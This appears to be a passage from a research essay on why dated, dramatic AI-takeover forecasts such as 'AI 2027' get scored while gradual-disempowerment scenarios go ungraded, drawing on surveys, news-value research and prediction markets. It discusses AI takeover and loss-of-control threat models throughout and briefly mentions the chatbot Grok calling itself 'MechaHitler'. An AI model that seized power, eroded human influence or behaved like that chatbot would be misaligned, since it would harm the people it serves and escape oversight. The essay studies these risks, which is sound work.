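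The large 2023 survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues criticise used a similar combined question. Casual talk of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is even less precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. "Loss of control" wouldn't be a safe substitute either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* finds that researchers disagree about what the phrase covers, and that Kulveit and colleagues don't explicitly present their own scenario under that name.

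Many of these estimates therefore include gradual disempowerment, but nobody can separate it from the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how a more precise question can exclude it. For its panel of experts and top-ranked forecasters, it defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. If 2% of the population died each year and nobody was born, 9.6% of people (1 − 0.98⁵) would die in any five years, which is just under the threshold. After a century the population would have fallen by 87% without ever meeting the definition. The AI version of the question also requires that AI cause the deaths directly, which would be hard to establish for Critch's Production Web. A future in which people lost all their influence but lived comfortably would not qualify either, because the definition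 depends on deaths.

Yet the same panel answered questions about slow political and economic change. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on a widely used index of democracy. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that there will be at least four by 2040. The experts also forecast how much Americans will report losing to cybercrime, a total that combines many separate frauds. They expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. So people who write forecasting questions do ask about diffuse harms when an index or an official statistic exists.

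### What the summit left out, and whom

The organisers of the summit also asked which areas should get more or less of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, at +0.78. Work on making the long-term future better scored +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. The reported categories also included AI-enabled bioterrorism and the welfare of digital minds, but not gradual loss of control, so a respondent who wanted more work on it had no obvious way to say so.

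The scores suggest that the community does not think only of rogue AI. Its leaders wanted more work on the concentration of human power and slightly less on AI takeover. One attendee also polled 16 people at the summit about which problems deserved a talented person's time. They ranked the concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with the governance of a world that already has advanced AI. Both third-place problems are close to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues. The poll had only 16 self-selected respondents, so it mainly shows that someone thought to include those problems as options.

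A commenter, apparently Jan Kulveit himself, objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared one cluster of views, given them essays by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that an event about existential risk naturally selects for people who care about it, that attendees' votes had decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the essays.

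Another commenter named five groups with distinct views, and placed himself and the first critic in one that studies interactions among many AI systems and social institutions. An attendee thought that roughly two and a half of the five were decently represented. If researchers who expect slow structural change rarely attend, a survey of attendees will undercount their forecasts even if every question is fair.

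### Why ask for dates

The typical threshold forecast gives a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The summit survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2033. The definition included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". Leaving out adoption makes the question cleaner, but adoption is what matters in Critch's and Kulveit's stories, where people lose influence when companies and governments actually replace them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not even a milestone, because no single level of capability will bring sudden effects. Unlike Kulveit, they regard AI as a normal technology, but if they are right about thresholds, a forecaster could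 correctly predict the date of AGI and still know little about when society will change.

Thresholds can also be less sharp than they look. Metaculus has a question on how long it will take to go from "weak" AGI to superintelligence. When a reader asked the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris for his answer, he declined because he suspected it would depend on fiddly details of how the question defined its terms. He did, however, estimate a roughly 35% chance of AI takeover in the next ten years.

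Still, threshold questions have a serious defence, which is that a good one can be settled clearly even when events are messy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute could say at once that this didn't count, because the models were already public. Nobody could have judged as quickly whether humans had lost influence that month.

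Dates also affect what people decide to do. At the summit, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more resources on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending fewer. A grantmaker needs to know which group is right. The date might matter just as much to Kulveit's scenario, since companies can't replace most workers until AI can do the work.

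Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can also have a practical reason to give it less work for now, which is that fewer people know what work to do on it. In an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, a reader asked how the field should divide its effort between that risk and the risk that an AI system behaves well until it can safely betray people. One defender of the paper replied that the second was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline".

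### Would people with aligned AI lose power?

The most important defence is that researchers have considered gradual disempowerment and found it less likely than the alternatives. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, argued this in notes that he called very rough. He agrees that people will no longer earn wages once AI does all the work, but he doesn't see why they would lose their income, because AI's output would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Similarly, he argues that AI may produce nearly all the culture people read and watch, but producers must offer what people want as long as people have the money.

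Davidson mainly objects that it is hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would keep competing until they lost everything. They are few enough to negotiate, and if they have solved alignment, each of them can ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser whether the present course will leave them powerless. He guesses that a future in which alignment succeeds and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks the world could wait to deal with the problem, since a gradual problem gives people time to study it with AI's help.

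One of the paper's authors had answered a similar objection elsewhere. He argued that even if everybody has a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives may fail to solve collective-action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might make peace, but they might also race to commit themselves to threats before the others could, or the weaker ones might reject a power-sharing deal because they expected it to ruin them slowly. He said his view depended on whether these problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, and admitted that he wasn't certain of the answer.

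Davidson thinks the leaders' situation is like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last because each side can punish the other for cheating. An example with invented figures shows what that depends on. Two leaders each gain 3 a year by limiting how much they hand over to AI. If one breaks the agreement, she gains 5 that year, and afterwards both race and gain 1 a year. Let *p* be the chance each year that the game continues for another. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *p*), and breaking it is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.9, these come to 30 and 14, so she keeps it. But suppose a year's head start in AI gives her a lasting advantage, so that she gains 4 a year afterwards instead of 1. Breaking the agreement is then worth 5 + 4*p*/(1 − *p*), or 41, and she breaks it. If her rival reasons in the same way, both will race from the start. Truthful advisers would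 help both leaders see this but wouldn't change it. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a lead in AI is reversible, which people can investigate.

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Those who object deploy less AI and fall behind. He thought this scenario was coherent, especially if AI is slightly misaligned without seeking power, but less likely than his main worries.

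Despite his scepticism, he finds it quite believable that competition could slowly strip most people of their influence while a small elite keeps its own, without anyone in that elite trying to seize power. He classes this as concentration of power, but it involves many actors and no deciding moment, so someone could accept all his objections to the paper and still expect a future without a climax. His argument for waiting also assumes that people will notice the problem in time, which is partly a job for forecasters.

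### Telling bias from judgement

If researchers neglect gradual disempowerment because they find it implausible, they should give it a low probability when asked about it separately. In a 2020 survey, they gave Christiano's Part I about the same probability as the alternatives. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group since Davidson and others published their objections, so researchers may have changed their minds for good reasons. Repeating the survey with the same wording would be an easy way to find out. A high probability would not by itself prove bias, because researchers might neglect a danger they thought likely if they didn't know how to work on it.

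To test whether the usual questions lead people to overlook slow futures, survey organisers could randomly divide respondents into three groups. The first would answer the combined question about extinction and permanent disempowerment. The second would give separate probabilities for losing control suddenly, losing it gradually, and every other route to the same outcomes. The third would give separate probabilities for two types of sudden loss of control, such as takeover by one AI system and takeover by several, and for all other routes combined. The third group is necessary because people often give a higher total when a question lists the parts of an event, whatever the parts are.

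Suppose the standard combined question produced an average of 25%, and the answers from the group given two types of takeover added up to 28%. If the total for the group that considered gradual loss separately was 29%, people probably already count gradual loss when they answer the standard question. A total of 40% would suggest that many of them don't, and that published figures for existential risk mostly reflect their fear of sudden futures. The respondents would have to come from more than one of the field's camps for the result to apply beyond the people surveyed.

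## Whether drama and use in advocacy decide which AI futures circulate

One explanation is that dramatic scenarios get scored because they reach more people, including the few who will later check them. A story with a villain, a date and a turning point is easier for journalists to report, for readers to remember and for campaigners to use as a warning. By contrast, most people outside the field have never heard of the Production Web, so they cannot score it.

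Audience size could strongly affect which scenarios get graded, even if nobody is prejudiced about what counts as a prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reader in 10,000 is willing to spend a few evenings grading a scenario. A scenario with a million readers would have about 100 willing graders, while one with 5,000 readers would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of having at least one.

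### Why a dam is news when it opens

The idea that slow events make poor news goes back at least to *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which lists twelve factors that help an event become news. One is how long the event takes to unfold. A murder happens between two issues of a daily paper, so the next issue can tell the whole story. A slower event goes unrecorded "unless it reaches some kind of dramatic climax". Newspapers ignore a dam while workers are building it, then report its inauguration. By the same reasoning, a daily paper would report an AI takeover but might have nothing to print in any given week of a gradual loss of human influence.

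Reporters also prefer events they can attribute to particular people. Galtung and Ruge offered several reasons, some of them practical. A person is easier to photograph than a social structure, and one interview can be enough for a story about a person, whereas a story about a structure takes many interviews and a lot of data. "AI 2027" centres on a leading laboratory, while Part I of Christiano's post describes corporations, regulators and police forces in general.

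Futures without a climax do fit some of the other factors. Bad news and news about powerful countries are more likely to be reported, and the end of human influence would be both. Galtung and Ruge also thought strength on one factor could make up for weakness on another. If an event needed exactly six of the twelve factors to become news, it could qualify in 924 ways. A future without a villain or a turning point would be at a disadvantage, but journalists might still cover it.

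The article's evidence is much thinner than its theory. Galtung and Ruge collected 1,262 cuttings about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus from four Norwegian newspapers. They could use these to test, for example, whether papers concentrate on leaders when a country is culturally distant. But all three crises were already dramatic enough to be in the news, so the cuttings couldn't show how many slow processes the papers had missed. Galtung and Ruge admitted that a proper test of their factors would involve watching journalists at work, and that they had no such data.

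They also noted that weeklies and yearbooks partly correct the neglect of trends. LessWrong's annual vote on older posts is more like a yearbook than a daily paper, which may have helped Christiano's post do so well in the vote.

### How many deaths put a disaster on television

Disasters provide a better test, because researchers can count the ones that television ignored. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening news on the main American networks mentioned about one in ten of them. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how many people each type of disaster would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption in the same country, on the same date, that affected the same number of people.

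| Type of disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one death in an eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The study's introduction gives a figure of 40,000 for droughts, but its results show that the figure is for food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg quote Andrew Natsios, an administrator of the US aid agency, who wrote that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes and eruptions.

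The order of the list is more reliable than the exact ratios. The published figures imply that doubling the number of deaths raises the chance of coverage by only about four percentage points, so closing the 64-point gap between a food shortage and an eruption takes some 15 doublings. If the true gap were 54 points, which is within the margin of error, the ratio would fall from 38,920 to about 7,000. Eisensee and Strömberg also normally counted only reports from two days before a disaster to 40 days after it. Because a famine has no obvious first day, they may have missed reports that came months later.

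Speed doesn't explain everything, either. A landslide can be over in minutes, yet it has to kill hundreds of times as many people as an earthquake to get similar news coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similarly mixed pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received a lot of coverage. Droughts and extreme temperatures received less, but so did floods, which often arrive quickly.

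News coverage also affected US disaster relief, which bears on the use of scenarios in advocacy. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, American television had covered a similar storm in India, and its victims had received relief. To test whether this was a coincidence, Eisensee and Strömberg studied disasters during the Olympic Games, which crowd out other news but are unrelated to how much help disaster victims abroad need. They found that a disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at another time.

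If officials respond to AI futures in the same way, a campaigner has good reason to prefer one that will make the news. Some people in the field already think about this. One respondent to the 2026 summit survey called takeover by humans more legible to politicians. But the theory is more likely to hold for foreign disasters, which Americans learn about mainly through the media. People might notice a slow loss of jobs or influence in their own town without seeing it on television.

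### Details that make an outcome seem likelier

Added detail can make a story more convincing even when it shouldn't. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. But the typical estimate was 0.47% for both events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

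*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that participants could not have taken the shorter statement to mean a breakdown without an invasion, because each group saw only one statement. The essay ends by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds, so the AI risk community has already been warned about this fallacy.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely, which may be part of why villains appeal to people. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students and asked them to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. One group's list said that he had killed an employee, and the other's said that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. Students ranked the murder as slightly more likely when the list gave the motive, although he could have killed the employee for many other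 reasons.

Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story is true, as with Hanson's long list of claims. If ten independent details are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%. A reader who judges the story by how plausible each step sounds may think its probability is closer to 80%.

The details of a careful scenario are rarely independent, though. If the first of ten details is 80% likely, and each later one is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario is about 50% likely (0.8 × 0.95⁹). A well-constructed chain of causes deserves more belief than a list of unrelated guesses, but it can't be more likely than its least likely step.

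Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps above an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. So a reader might dismiss each of Critch's three routes in turn without noticing how much likelier it is that at least one of them will happen than any particular one.

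None of these experiments involved a climax. Tversky and Kahneman added causes and motives to their scenarios, and Critch's stories have plenty of both. If the effect carries over to AI futures, it should help detailed accounts more than abstract ones, whether or not they end in a takeover. The details that may lead readers to believe "AI 2027" too readily also let the AI Futures Project grade it.

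### What Vox made of Christiano's post

Galtung and Ruge predicted that at each step between an event and its readers, people would exaggerate whatever had made it newsworthy. Dylan Matthews left robot armies out of both parts of *What failure looks like* in his 2019 Vox article, the one that worried Shulman, although this prediction might have led us to expect a journalist to add them. In his version of Part II, society breaks down, and persuasive machines go on giving advice that some people follow.

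Shulman and Christiano agreed that Matthews had misunderstood the word "influence". Matthews took it to mean influence over other people, like the influence an entrepreneur needs over investors. Christiano had meant something much broader, with control of the military as a central example. He accepted some of the blame and said he should change the word.

Christiano thought Matthews had described Part I more accurately than Part II. He also thought Part I suited the article better, because Part II "really is more like Terminator", the film series in which machines wage war on humanity. He couldn't tell whether Matthews had misunderstood Part II and told a less dramatic story as a result, or had started with that story and made Part II fit it.

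Either way, a large news outlet covered a future without a climax and made the other half of the post less dramatic to match. Galtung and Ruge's theory can explain this coverage, since surprise is also on their list and an AI catastrophe that doesn't resemble the films is surprising. But the theory is weak because its twelve factors can compensate for one another, so someone could use it to explain almost any article after it appeared.

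Wei Dai worried that readers would take one vivid story for the only danger. The story he meant was Christiano's, so his worry also fits poorly with the idea that only a climax is memorable. Dai had made a related mistake himself. He missed a sentence that limited the post to failures of intent alignment, partly because of a formatting error on the site where he read it, and thought Christiano was describing how AI would go wrong in general.

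### "AI 2027" in the press and in Washington

The reception of "AI 2027" fits the claim much better. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, published six weeks after it came out, the New York Times columnist Douthat (2025) began by asking Kokotajlo when Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, would be fully operational. The headline included the phrase "Total A.I. Domination", and the line beneath it suggested that losing your job, one of the main outcomes in several slower futures, might be the best case.

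JD Vance, the American vice president, later told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports this and adds that the scenario "created waves among AI researchers and the media." Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced its sequel on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the scenario had millions of readers. The host of a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, mentioned doubts about the scenario's speculative leaps but thought few people could deny that it had provoked a strong reaction.

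AI 2027 had advantages besides its climax over Christiano's post, which was a ten-minute read on a forum. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who helped write the scenario, emphasises how well Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts had turned out. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI in a dispute that the New York Times covered, and one of his co-authors was ranked first on a forecasting platform. Alexander helped publicise the scenario by going on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Kokotajlo, and he hoped his own celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo.

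The date in the title was also earlier, and so more dramatic, than the team's median estimates. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved to 2028, and other members of the team had later dates. Alexander writes that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they considered possible. Nothing in his account suggests that they kept the year for publicity, but someone who remembers only the title will remember the earlier date.

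In July 2026 the AI Futures Project used its audience to argue for a policy in a new scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A". The scenario describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, while companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly. Axios mentioned the first scenario and Vance's attention to it in an early report. Galtung and Ruge had predicted that a subject that had once made headlines would stay in the news more easily. A scenario about a decade of slow, cautious change got press attention partly because the same people had earlier described a fast catastrophe. Despite Vance's attention to the first scenario, Kokotajlo told Axios that he would recommend what he thought was good even if his audience probably wouldn't listen.

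It is hard to know how much of this success a future without a climax could have had. Christiano's warning in November 2026, which made the news, included a takeover and a three-year limit, but he is also far better known than he was in 2019. To isolate the effect of a climax, someone would have to compare futures with and without one while keeping the authors, date and publicity the same.

### A market scare without a takeover

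Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when companies have replaced office workers with AI systems and the workers have stopped spending. Lower sales push companies to cut costs by buying still more AI. American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. As in Critch's stories, the damage comes from many companies making sensible decisions, with no laboratory leading events and no AI system seizing power.

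The memo's stated aims are as modest as those of any description of a slow future. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the memo's opening, which calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its sole purpose is to model a possibility that others had relatively neglected.

Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read it on X anyway, and that more than a dozen news outlets covered it by the end of the day. IBM's shares fell nearly 13%, and the investment firm KKR's fell 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the week's dip may have been the first caused in part by "a self-published work of fiction". The economist Krugman compared the reaction, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

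The timing doesn't prove that the memo moved prices. Bloomberg notes that fears about cheaper Chinese competition in AI and a possible bubble had set off several waves of selling over the previous year, so investors were already nervous when Citrini published it. The attention the memo received is much better documented. Fortune (2026) reports that within days the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal based on current economic data. Aberdeen Investments, an asset manager, added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to the risks it considers, crediting the memo but changing the economics to make them more coherent.

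An account of AI can therefore become famous without a takeover or a villain, though it may still need drama. Newspapers readily report stock market crashes, and Citrini fitted the whole process into a little over two years. Linas objects that this pace would require the economy to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has. The memo also concerned its readers' own money, which Galtung and Ruge would have counted in its favour under relevance. Its fame is evidence that takeovers are not the only AI futures that attract attention, but we can infer little from it about how much attention a decline over 30 years would get.

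### From attention to a score

The memo also had a prediction market within three days, which Christiano's post has never had. On 25 February, Kalshi opened trading on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen before July 2028. People on such a market buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price works as a rough probability. The price began at around 10% and soon rose above 30%, with more than $14 million changing hands. By mid-June it was 29%, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), though trading in the previous 24 hours had come to less than $1,000. A price of 29% when the market closed would earn a Brier score of 0.08 if the scenario did not happen and 0.50 if it did.

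This supports the claim that graders score what is already getting attention, and it shows again that an author's disclaimer doesn't prevent scoring. But attention alone can't have been enough, because Vox brought Part I to a general audience in 2019 and no scorecard seems to have followed. Citrini supplied a month, an unemployment rate and a fall in share prices, which gave anyone writing rules for a prediction market most of what they needed.

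The rules, as Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* gives them, require at least three of five things to happen:

- unemployment rises above 10%
- the S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the market opened
- house prices fall more than 10% in a year in at least one of six large cities
- labour's share of national income drops below 50%
- consumer prices are lower than a year earlier

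Kulveit and colleagues, whose account has no climax, expect the labour share to shrink slowly towards zero. An alarming two-year story has therefore led people to bet, in part, on something their account also predicts.

None of the five conditions mentions AI. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 would have met the three on share prices, house prices and consumer prices. Traders who bet "yes" on the Citrini scenario could therefore win because of another banking crisis, even if AI had replaced hardly any workers. To score Citrini's explanation as well, the market would have needed a rule for deciding whether AI had caused the losses. Part I is hard to grade for the same reason.

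## Dated and undated AI futures compared, with and without a climax

"AI 2027" has dates, a climax, well-known authors and millions of readers. Christiano's Part I has no dates, no climax and far fewer readers. Comparing only these two can't show which difference matters to the people who score futures. Futures that have dates or a climax, but not both, are more useful for this.

Some AI futures are dated and others are not. Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", published in 2021, goes year by year from 2022 to 2026 and stops before any decisive event. "A History of the Future, 2025–2040", by the blogger L Rudolf L, extends much further and is deliberately specific about what might happen if current trends in AI continue. Citrini's memo about mass unemployment is also dated and has no takeover. By contrast, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone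 Dies* describe AI taking over the world but don't specify a year.

| | With a climax | Without a climax |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | "AI 2027": several scorecards. "Situational Awareness": several scorecards | "What 2026 Looks Like": two evaluations. Citrini's memo: a prediction market. "A History of the Future": apparently none |
| Undated | *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: no well-known scorecard | Christiano's Part I, Critch's Production Web and *Gradual Disempowerment*: apparently none |

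### "AI 2027" before its climax

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are often vague, and tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and used the results to calculate the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65, and other ways of combining the results gave between 0.58 and 0.66.

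Some predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, but the scenario had predicted that companies would be worth that much in June. The scenario also predicted that scores on the SWE-bench programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the best system scored 74.5%.

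The AI Futures Project averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. In an invented example, those seven score 0.9 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, score 0.6. The average across predictions is then (7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6) / 15 = 0.74, and the average across categories is (0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.66. The AI Futures Project prefers the category figure because it considers computing power less central than what AI systems can do. That choice lowered its own score, but a less scrupulous grader could have reported 84% from the same data. Publishing a weighting rule with the scenario would have prevented graders from choosing the weighting afterward.

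Even a single prediction can have two scores. One team predicted how fast the "time horizon" of AI systems would grow, meaning the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace implied by the team's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the team had shown readers. The scores differ because the graph contained an error.

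The AI Futures Project also used the multiplier from its grading to revise its forecast. In the scenario, the rapid improvement from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months becomes about 32, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Critch could not have revised the Production Web in this way because it has no schedule.

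Later gradings were more favorable to the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) found that one important quantity was ahead of the scenario. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

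That comparison depends on one uncertain estimate, since METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. On this point, the 2025 story also did better than the same team's 2026 forecast. Three months earlier, the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

Independent reviewers have graded the scenario too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reviewed it after six months and found, for example, that on 3 October a system had beaten the August projection for a test of computer use. The result came from a revised version of the test, which the review treated as interchangeable with the original. A consultant in Hamburg followed 53 predictions for *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) and by April had marked 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. Most predictions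 about AI's capabilities were running late, while several about its dangers had come true early. One of Anthropic's models had found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before its counterpart in the scenario.

None of these gradings tests the climax, because nothing about it can be graded yet. People have mostly graded revenue, test scores, computing power and similar trends, all of which could appear in a future without a climax. The climax may still have attracted the graders.

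A good score for 2025 is also weak evidence about 2027, because many sceptics expected much the same of 2025. One sceptical reader on LessWrong wrote that their own technical expectations don't differ significantly from the scenario's until the start of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. In 2028 a grader could check whether rapid self-improvement began on time, but would need a rule for scoring endings that can't both happen.

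Another reader observed that the graders could be rigorous about test scores and revenue but had no way to grade claims about alignment. The lack of a serious failure so far doesn't confirm that a model shares its developers' goals. The AI Futures Project had trouble even with a more concrete claim about behaviour. In the scenario, by late 2025 AI systems no longer produced incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users and partly on its own, and the graders couldn't decide whether that counted.

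### Three answers to a $100 billion question

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", like "AI 2027", has both dates and a climax. In mid-2026, two years after the essays came out, an Effective Altruism Forum member published a scorecard that listed three of his predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open. The last two, the intelligence explosion and the decisive advantage from superintelligence, were too early to grade. As with "AI 2027", the verdicts cover only the years before the climax.

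The grader marked wrong the prediction that openly available models would fade while American companies kept their lead to themselves. By 2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. A commenter replied that investors clearly still believed in the American lead. The grader conceded that open models could thrive without ending that lead, but kept the verdict. They had said in advance, as few graders do, what would make them reopen it: the gap growing beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

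Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Graders have disagreed widely about this prediction, even though it looks easy to check. An evaluation from March 2026, for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, called it his clearest miss because the most generous figure was about $60 billion. The two-year scorecard cited figures for OpenAI and Anthropic that add up to about $45 billion. AI Prophecy Index (2025), a ledger of forecasts that also relies on AI for its assessments, marked the prediction as confirmed. It counted all the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, more than $270 billion, although much of that has nothing to do with AI.

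This prediction fails the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as AI revenue. People scored it anyway, which suggests that they need less precision than the test demands. The prediction had a deadline, and once that was near, each grader could supply a definition. Letting graders do this produces more scorecards but lowers their quality. The two-year scorecard warns that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will favour numerical claims over strategic ones that may matter more.

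### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

"What 2026 Looks Like" shows what happens to dated predictions without a climax. It's an imperfect example, since it lacks a climax partly because it stops in 2026. Someone who expected a takeover in 2027 could have written every word of it. But it describes many companies and governments changing society over several years, as well as the cultural effects that interest Kulveit and colleagues.

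*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracts everything that could reasonably count as a prediction from the sections on 2022 to 2024 and grades 35 of them.

| Verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

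The evaluation's totals of eight partly correct and six wrong predictions don't match its yearly figures, as a commenter pointed out. It also reports an average score of 1.43, with two points for a correct prediction and one for a partly correct one, but the yearly figures give (19 × 2 + 9) / 35 = 1.34. The record still looks unusually good with these errors corrected. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last.

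The evaluator spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions were as vague as anything in Christiano's post. "The hype is building" appeared in the section on 2022, so it became the prediction that hype would build in 2022, although nobody defined hype. The same sentence in Critch's story would probably have gone ungraded because a reader wouldn't know which year to check. For an informal grader, a year at the top of a section can largely substitute for resolution criteria.

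The evaluator also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), using a system that the research group Arb devised for assessing earlier futurists. Arb gave the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov an average of 0.82 out of 2 for correctness. He was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so comparing him with Kokotajlo would be unfair. But Arb's scoring shows that people sometimes grade forecasts of ordinary change over decades.

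An attempt to automate the evaluation used OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, to extract predictions from the text. The model gave a deadline of 2030 to a passage about Chinese propaganda and Taiwan that Kokotajlo had placed in 2024. Newer models are far more capable, but anyone who uses one to grade an undated account such as Christiano's Part I should check whether the model has added dates that aren't in the text.

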